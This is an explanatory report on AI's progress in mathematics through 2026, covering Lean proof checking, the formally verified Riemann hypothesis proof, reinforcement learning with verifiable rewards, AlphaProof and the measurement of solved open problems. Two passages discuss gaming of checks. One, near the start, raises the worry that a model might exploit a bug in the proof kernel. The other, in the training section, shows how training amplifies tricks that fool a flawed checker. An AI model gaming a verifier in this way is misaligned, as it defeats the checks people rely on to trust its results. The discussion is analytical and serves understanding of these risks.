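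The on-screen display can also be misleading when the kernel is sound. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes how a bug in Lean's text handling put check marks beside a nonsensical short proof of the theorem.

Lean's developers responded by making it easier to export a proof and check it again elsewhere. Lean has also come with four extra kernels since October (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and its proof under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. A fault in the software that runs con-leche could still cause an error, so Breitner also had AI translate it into Rust, as a kernel called con-ron.

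Some people worry that an AI model told to prove a hard theorem might look for a bug in the kernel instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen any model try this unless asked to.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the "trivial" zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

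Mathlib has contained a formal statement of the hypothesis since before the proof existed:

```
∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
  (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and the value Mathlib gives the zeta function at 1 is artificial.

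Levent Alpöge and Claude found the proof between 6 October and 16 November 2026, according to the timeline in Alpöge's announcement. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it descends from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a similar hypothesis about curves over finite number systems. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, even if each zero is counted as many times as it repeats. So if someone constructs a polynomial with a zero that repeats many times at every point of a curve, the polynomial's degree limits how many points the curve can have.

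Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating one with a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. The work was less automatic than OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through many rounds of attempts.

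On 20 November, Alpöge released 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code in 175,187 files. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that one person would need more than 13 working years to read the code for Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Volunteers checked the proof without trying to read all of the code. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Somebody then wrote a short file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly that statement. Lean's own kernel and several independent kernels accepted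 the proof. The communities certified the proof on 21 November.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The checker nanoda accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the proof depends. The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

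The size of the proof still caused practical problems. Maier notes that on 22 November some of the slowest checks, including a full run of the official comparison program, had not finished. Three days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. In Rubinstein's test, which took five hours, the official program confirmed the statements and all six kernels accepted the proof. On Cutts's assumptions, a person could read this version, though not necessarily understand it, in about 16 working days.

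Someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true can read just the short statement above, without reading either version, as long as they are satisfied that Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is the usual one. There is good evidence that it is. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how Loeffler, Stoll and others developed this part of Mathlib and used it to prove a classical theorem about primes. That proof would have been unlikely to work if the definition were faulty. Maier adds that volunteers combined the new proof with earlier formal work to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers already known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

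The guarantee could still fail if the axioms contradict one another, or if six kernels share an error that affects this proof. Both possibilities are remote, because the axioms are about as strong as those mathematicians already rely on, and most of the kernels have different authors or designs.

### Errors in ordinary published proofs

Only human referees have checked most mathematics, and they may miss errors even in important work. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Torres says another expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, several people had used AI models to find apparent problems in it.

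Large surveys of errors have only become possible with AI, and most count warnings that nobody has confirmed. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, scanned more than 65,000 papers from a preprint server and flagged errors in 3.6 to 13.6 per cent of them, depending on the field. In December 2026 Google DeepMind published Lean versions of about 28,000 papers and marked 1,109 of them, or 4 per cent, as containing an important claim that had turned out false. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), DeepMind warns that a mismatch does not prove the paper wrong, because the AI may have mistranslated it.

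Smaller studies in which people examined the results suggest that many of the warnings are justified. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged five, all of which contained real mistakes. He says mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in public. In the study of 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, seven were false as printed because an assumption was missing from the paper.

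Most of those seven assumptions were trivial, so the theorems were easy to repair. This seems typical. Gwern collected many accounts of mathematical errors and found that flawed proofs of true theorems were much more common than false theorems. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviews new mathematics, reportedly said that most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. The mathematician Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and she could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems.

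Some systematic evidence shows the same pattern as these anecdotes. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich had AI look for counterexamples to claims in 656 preprints from before August 2026. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), he classed about 6 per cent of the papers as having a major error, meaning a central claim needed reworking, and another 30 per cent as having an error with a simple repair. Among 137 papers from August and September, the shares were 1.5 and 16 per cent, perhaps because many mathematicians now run their drafts through AI before posting them. The 1.5 per cent is only two papers, so the fall in major errors is much less certain than the fall in minor ones.

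A likely reason for the pattern is that mathematicians rarely believe a theorem only because of its proof. They have usually also tried examples and seen how the result fits with others, and this evidence still counts if the proof contains a mistake. They can still be wrong. Josip Plemelj published a solution to one of Hilbert's famous problems in 1908, but Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989.

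These errors matter more when the theorem itself is false than when only its proof is flawed. Suppose a theorem depends on 100 earlier results. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all are true is 37 per cent. If each instead has a 1 per cent chance of having a flawed proof, and only one flawed proof in ten belongs to a false theorem, the chance is 90 per cent. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that an AI whose papers were 99 per cent reliable would be useless, because nobody could safely build on them. That is too strong, since mathematicians have managed with similar error rates.

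Mistakes in AI-written papers may not be as harmless, since a model can produce hundreds of results before anyone has tested them against examples or other knowledge. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes an early case. Buzzard notes that a sign error led to the withdrawals, and that none of the three papers had come with Lean code.

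## How an exact check lets AI learn and search

A check can help an AI system find a proof as well as certify a finished one. Developers use checks in training to reward a model for successful attempts, and in search to pick out one good attempt among thousands of bad ones. Both uses require far more checks than human referees could do.

### Learning from verdicts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts with a language model already trained to predict text, including a great deal of mathematics. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several attempts, typically 8 or 16. The attempts differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the known one. The usual rule, set out in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), is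 a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with other problems.

Many developers score each attempt by comparing its reward with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every attempt is exactly average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of training therefore works on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

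The reward need not depend on the model's reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 with separate rewards for a correct final answer and the correct format. The steps in between earned no reward, yet the model began to check its own work. But a bad argument can end in the right answer, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that the written reasoning supports them. Formal proofs avoid this problem because Lean checks every step.

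An exact check gives the same correct verdict every time, so developers can repeat the cycle millions of times without teaching the model anything false. Random errors in a check would slow learning down but largely cancel out over many attempts. Errors that favour a particular kind of wrong answer are much worse, because training amplifies them. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 uses a trick that always fools the check, while honest attempts pass 10 per cent of the time. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to how often it passes, the ratio of tricks to honest attempts grows tenfold each round. Tricks make up half of all attempts after four rounds and 99 per cent after six. A trick can pass an exact check only if the specification or the checker has a fault.

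### Finding one right answer among thousands

If each attempt at a problem has an independent probability p of being right, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a system gets one attempt in 1,000 right, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 5,000 independent attempts, and an exact check will identify a correct one.

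The value of making many attempts depends heavily on how accurate the check is. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the check passes every right answer but also 1 per cent of wrong ones. Among 5,000 attempts, it would accept about 5 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so only about 9 per cent of the accepted answers would be right. With the same check on an easier problem, where one attempt in ten is right, about 92 per cent of the accepted answers would be right. Harder problems need stricter checks. If one attempt in 1,000 is right, the check can pass no more than about one wrong answer in 9,000 for 90 per cent of the accepted answers to be right.

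A second check with the same error rate would achieve this if their errors were independent. But a proof that fools one grader may well fool another. In tests reported in *LeanPRM* (2026), four AI graders all misjudged the same 26 proofs.

The formula for pass@k also overestimates success when applied to an average success rate. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a small model on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school contest. Its success rate on a single attempt was 10.3 per cent. If that had been its chance on every problem, it would have solved 82 per cent of them with 16 attempts at each. It actually solved 31 per cent, because it often solved some problems and hardly ever solved others.

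### Checking each step

A long proof is a harder case, because a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it gets a whole 500-step proof right in only 0.7 per cent of attempts. If it can check only the finished proof, it needs about 150 complete attempts on average, or some 76,000 steps. If it can check each step and retry the ones that fail, it needs only about 505 steps (500/0.99).

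| Reliability per step | Chance that all 500 steps are right | Average number of step attempts with a check on each |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | about 1 in 10²³ | 556 |
| 99 per cent | about 1 in 150 | 505 |
| 99.9 per cent | 61 per cent | 501 |

Even a rather unreliable model can write a very long proof if every step is checked, provided it can find steps that lead towards the theorem. The check confirms only that a step is valid. A system can take valid steps forever without proving anything interesting, so skill in choosing among them remains valuable.

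People can also check an AI's proofs themselves, though slowly. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT in October 2025 on a problem in optimisation that had been open since 1983. The model kept producing wrong proofs, but the steps before the mistake were often correct and sometimes useful. Ryu saved the correct steps, discarded the rest and asked again. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and the full result followed a few days later.

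### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean for both training and search. Its core is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, small by the standards of language models. The network takes as input the current state of a proof, which consists of the available assumptions and what remains to be shown. It suggests tactics, which are instructions like "obtain" and "exact" in the earlier Lean example, and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, discards any that Lean rejects, and mostly explores the branches that look closest to completion. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the program must prove them all.

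Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained AlphaProof. The network first learned from code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 examples of tactics that people had used in Mathlib. Practice by trial and error required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Many translations must have been inaccurate, but this did little harm, because proving or disproving a mistranslated problem is still good practice as long as the statement is definite. The main training took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips running for 20 days.

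For the hardest problems AlphaProof also trained on the spot. Another model wrote many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practised on those before returning to the original. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), leaving out geometry, more computing helped, but by less and less:

| Computing per problem | Method | Problems solved |
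|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33 per cent |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 44 per cent |
| 50 TPU-days | Practice on variants | 54 per cent |
| 500 TPU-days | Practice on variants | 58 per cent |

The last row represents 360,000 times as much computing as the first.

At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some required an answer as well as a proof, so a language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems, including one that only five human contestants solved, and took two to three days on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal and the first medal-level result by an AI system.

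### AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems where the check gives a score, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A language model writes a program that constructs an arrangement, and a checker scores the arrangement. AlphaEvolve keeps the programs with good scores, asks the model to alter them, and scores the new versions. The programs improve without any change to the language model.

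A score shows which of two imperfect attempts is better, which a verdict of right or wrong cannot do. This lets the search improve in small steps even if no single attempt would solve the problem outright. However, a high score does not prove that nothing better exists.

Four mathematicians, including Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in early 2025. Quanta Magazine reports that it slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. One of the four, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert could have found any one of these results in a few months, whereas AlphaEvolve took a day or two. Later that year, another group asked it for pairs of permutations that scored highly on a certain measure of complexity. In searching for higher scores, it produced a program that built high-dimensional cubes in a structure that mathematicians had studied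 for 50 years. Nobody had asked for these cubes, and the group had to read the program to notice them.

### Testing verifier's law

Jason Wei argues for "verifier's law", the claim that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He judges verifiability by five properties, including speed and low noise, and his main example is AlphaEvolve. He reasons that a neural network can learn more on highly verifiable tasks because each fast and accurate check allows another useful adjustment. He also points out that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or test cases in advance.

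"Proportional" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Wei gives no scale for verifiability or ease of training, so nobody can tell whether doubling one doubles the other. Much of his evidence also comes from benchmarks that became popular partly because they are easy to check. The law is therefore best read as a generalisation.

AlphaProof's results are a better test. Even with the most computing power, AlphaProof solved only 20 per cent of the past IMO problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, compared with 73 per cent in algebra and 76 per cent in number theory. Lean checks proofs equally strictly in all three subjects, so verifiability cannot explain the gap. Combinatorics may be harder to express in Lean, or its problems may have less in common with one another, so that practice on one helps less with the next.

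Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is easy to verify and possible to solve. Factoring the product of two secret thousand-digit primes is extremely easy to verify, since it takes one multiplication. But a model that guesses factors will practically never succeed, so it will practically never receive a reward to learn from. Wei could reply that this task is not possible to solve, but the same reply could explain away any failure. To be useful, the prediction must also require that the model sometimes succeeds, or at least gets some signal when it is getting closer.

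Training can also succeed without an exact check. In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver medal, an OpenAI model solved five of the six IMO problems without Lean.

### Proofs in prose

OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, under the contestants' time limits and without tools, according to an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the three researchers responsible, describes their approach as general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify. A month earlier, Tao had doubted that training on such proofs was practical, saying "You can't hire enough humans to grade those" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*).

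When human graders are scarce, developers can train a model to grade instead. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), one model looks for faults in written proofs, and its verdict becomes the reward for training another model to write proofs. Such graders sometimes report faults that don't exist, so a further check tests whether the reported faults are real. As the writer improves, its proofs become harder to grade. The developers then use more computing power to grade the difficult ones and train a better grader on the results.

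Lean can help train graders even if the final system never uses Lean. For *LeanPRM*, researchers took prose proofs that had a matching formal version. They labelled a proof as correct if Lean accepted the formal version and a model confirmed that the two versions matched step by step. They then trained a separate small model on about 10,000 labelled proofs to grade proofs written in prose. The labels are not exact, because the matching depends on a model's judgement.

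In the mathematical discoveries of 2026, formal proof often came last. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, presents solutions to problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. The model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into papers, and it then wrote the Lean proofs. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices. Most results in OpenAI's larger October release had no complete Lean certificate. Leech and colleagues record that the company repaired 14 papers within four days, in addition to the three it withdrew. They estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing, which rules out a search by thousands of AI agents at once, so the model must have been skilled enough to succeed without one.

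Some strong systems do use Lean throughout the search. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two of them solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. One of them, described in *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026), is the general coding assistant Claude Code with a set of tools for Lean. A different general model first writes a solution in prose, and another copy of that model looks for mistakes, which gives Claude Code a plan to formalise. Eighteen months earlier, AlphaProof had needed a network specially trained for Lean.

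AI companies publish little about how they train their best models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the training uses formal proof. A model that can formalise its own research has probably practised in Lean. Still, the record suggests that the strongest systems of 2026 find many of their arguments in prose and use formal checking mainly to confirm them. The Riemann hypothesis was an exception, because no referee could have checked a 250,000-page proof. For most other results, finding the proof seems to have required only a grader that was right often enough. Exact checks therefore explain less of the recent progress than people often suppose, although they can be used to test and train the graders.

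### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tested models before and after this training, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made correct reasoning more frequent without adding new reasoning.

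Zhang and colleagues found much the same in October 2026. They compared a small model before and after training, and a hybrid in which the untrained model generated most of the text. The hybrid used the trained model's choice only where the two models preferred different tokens, which was about 4 per cent of the time.

| Attempts per problem | Untrained model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
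| 1 | 10.3 per cent solved | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

In the main experiment, the borrowed tokens recovered about 90 per cent of the improvement in single-attempt success that came from training. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35 per cent by itself. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the untrained model to write "Wait" at fixed points more than halved its success rate. The skill therefore seems to lie in stopping to check at the right moments. The hybrid also solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model, which suggests that the trained model's choices were useful but that training had made its attempts too similar.

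Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their original models, all of which could already reason at length. Yang divided the improvement into finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight tries. The last part was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, just 3.5 per cent held up when Yang sampled more attempts or read the solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that training changed what models wrote but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic.

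If training mostly brings out existing skill, the exactness of the reward may matter less than it seems. Yang cites an earlier study in which spurious rewards, unrelated to whether an answer was correct, produced much of the usual gain.

Other researchers think these comparisons are biased against training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model which solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem cannot improve the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's attempts less varied and so lower its score on other problems. In their experiment, training for 20 passes through the data instead of 5 raised the single-attempt score only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and lowered the 256-attempt score from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

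Despite this decline, Chen and colleagues found that early in training the model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number. They then trained only on problems where every sampled attempt had failed, so the model could learn only what to avoid. Its 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

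Scoring by final answer may also overstate the untrained models' ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing at random 256 times per problem would solve 23 per cent of the problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies that examined the reasoning as well as the answer and reached more favourable conclusions about training.

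The two sides are also closer than they appear, because greater reliability on small steps can produce a new ability on long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training strengthens simple skills until the model can combine them in ways that the original model could not. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete a 500-step proof about once in 10²³ attempts, which is too rare for any experiment to detect. At 99 per cent, it would succeed about once in 150 attempts. This improvement in reliability would look like a new ability to someone who tested only whole proofs.

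AlphaProof's results suggest that long training can produce such a change. Hubert and colleagues report that the final version solved about 30 per cent of past IMO problems with 300 steps of search, a level that earlier versions did not reach even with vastly more search. AlphaProof's network is no larger than many of the models in the sceptical studies, but it started with much less skill at the task and trained on tens of millions of problems.

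## How far AI has gone in mathematics, and how the gain is measured

In the summer of 2025 the best AI systems could solve contest problems meant for gifted school pupils. By the end of 2026 they had solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and in one case for more than 160 years. The systems clearly became more skilled in between, but AI companies also chose which problems to attempt and spent far more on some than on others. A list of successes does not show how much each of these factors contributed.

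### From contests to open problems

AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. As Quanta Magazine points out, this did not show that they could do research, because Olympiad problems have known answers.

The first open problems that AI solved were minor ones among the thousands that Paul Erdős posed. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester had collected more than 1,200 of them on a website, giving hobbyists and companies a list of targets. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts how two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced an AI solution on Christmas Day 2025, but within hours someone noticed that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. By 4 January they had solved another, about divisibility, and nobody could find an earlier proof. That month a team led by Google DeepMind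 ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures listed as open on the site. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so most of its successes came from searching the literature.

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 was the first AI result of historic importance. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. The disproof used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". According to Quanta Magazine, people improved the result within weeks and used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

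In July, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Fable to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, points very close together never land on the same spot, and the conjecture was that no two points ever do. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that in Alpöge's example the determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different points land on the same spot. Two more conjectures, one 30 years old and the other 153, were proved false before the end of the month, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

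On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that the company had also tried other major problems without success and had not solved any of the Millennium Prize Problems. Five weeks later the company announced that it had solved one. Its large October release came next, followed in November by Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

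The news site Radar Digital reported that Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture on 2 December. The conjecture predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how far a number system is from having unique factorisation into primes. A team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano produced the proof, and a computer checked the main theorems.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

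OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but controversial. One reason for the controversy was a priority dispute with OpenAI, which led mathematicians working on the same problem to publish their results early, according to Spektrum's *Millennium-Problem*. Nobody seriously doubts the theorem, and even Bastounis and colleagues accept that OpenAI's Lean code proves it.

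The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, is more reserved. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but still refers to "claims" that Navier–Stokes has been settled. The institute is in no hurry to award either prize, because its rules concern the wide acceptance that comes from understanding as well as correctness. It does not mention the result on a second Millennium problem that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced in November, so that result is best treated as unconfirmed.

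### The release of 6 October

OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, one for each problem on which its model had made progress. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The percentages that Leech and colleagues cite then give roughly these numbers:

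| Outcome | Problems | Share of all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | 234 | 6 per cent |
| Special cases solved | 100 | 2.5 per cent |
| Other progress | 38 | 1 per cent |
| No published result | 3,630 | 91 per cent |

The model therefore failed on most of the problems it tried. It still solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list compiled by the website ProofAtlas, and Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the solutions worthy of a Fields Medal.

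One of these concerns the zeros of the zeta function. All nontrivial zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which ruled out a quarter of the strip. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded this result about six weeks later.

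Another result settles whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known the answer for whole numbers since 1970. The new proof relies on two other results from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the release had complete Lean certificates on 10 October, while the Xena Project reported in November that about 45 per cent of papers had Lean proofs. OpenAI had promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add further formal proofs as it obtained them, which could account for the whole difference. The figures may also count different things, since there are almost twice as many papers as problems. On either figure, more than half of the release depended on ordinary checking. The three withdrawals and 14 repairs in the first four days were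 few for so many new papers, but experts cannot read hundreds of papers in that time.

Leech and colleagues based their rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result on OpenAI's statement that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which covers only the successes. OpenAI made nearly 11 attempts for every result. If each failure cost as much as a success, the true cost was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

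Mathematicians complained that they could not judge the release properly. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton objected that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems or how often the model failed. OpenAI did publish the number of problems attempted, so readers can work out the overall failure rate. The selection matters more, because 4,000 problems that looked promising for AI would give a much higher success rate than 4,000 chosen at random.

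### Counting the most-discussed problems

One way around this difficulty is to fix a list of problems by a rule unrelated to AI and count how many anyone has solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

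Thirty-two problems in six months is an annual rate of 64, which is 16 times the old record and more than 60 times the average for the earlier period. The count includes problems that people solved with a lot of help from AI, so it measures what mathematicians and AI achieved together.

Ranking problems by mentions has a clear advantage over using a company's own list, because OpenAI cannot raise the count by choosing easy problems. But mentions measure attention, which is only loosely related to difficulty or importance. Papers often mention the Riemann hypothesis because so many theorems assume it, while an equally deep question in a small field may appear in few papers. A problem with a distinctive name is also easier to count than one that authors describe in different ways. Each problem counts only once, so solving the Riemann hypothesis would add no more to the total than solving a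 conjecture that specialists had nearly settled.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and pick the more important one, considering fame, reach across fields and practical value. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus, and the models that rank the problems may share biases with the models that solve them. Still, AI did well on prominent problems under both rankings, so its success cannot be due entirely to obscure questions that nobody had seriously tried.

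The pace that djbinder measured cannot last, because at most 68 of the 100 problems remain. Part of the surge comes from AI working through a backlog built up over generations. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), says that good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion". He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, since even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first.

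Counts of solved open problems also have a built-in threshold. Suppose people have solved every problem up to difficulty 100, and there are ten open problems for each point of difficulty above that. A system with skill 90 or 100 solves none of the open problems, but one with skill 110 solves 100 of them. Even steady returns to skill would therefore produce a sudden surge of new results as AI overtook people. Such a surge shows that extra skill is very productive just beyond the human frontier, but not that each further gain in skill will produce more than the last.

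### Skill, spending and the choice of problems

Success rates are hard to compare over time, because the problems change. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran the first large evaluation of AI on open problems with formal proofs. Their best agent solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5 per cent) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (9 per cent). In August a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the problems it tried before publishing its ten. In October the company fully solved 6 per cent, slightly more than most of these figures, and many of the problems were far more important. Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The company's models are unlikely to have become worse by October, so it had probably set them harder problems.

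Spending per problem changed much less than the results did. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their Erdős results in May cost a few hundred dollars per problem. The ten solutions in August cost about $200 each, and the October results between $100 and $1,000. Within five months, and for similar sums, AI went from solving mostly minor questions to solving many of the central problems of whole fields. This is the best evidence that the gains came from more capable systems and not just from companies paying for more attempts.

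The comparison is rough. If the May figure is per attempt, then at $300 an attempt the nine Erdős solutions cost about $12,000 each. The figures also exclude the cost of training the models, and computing gets cheaper each year.

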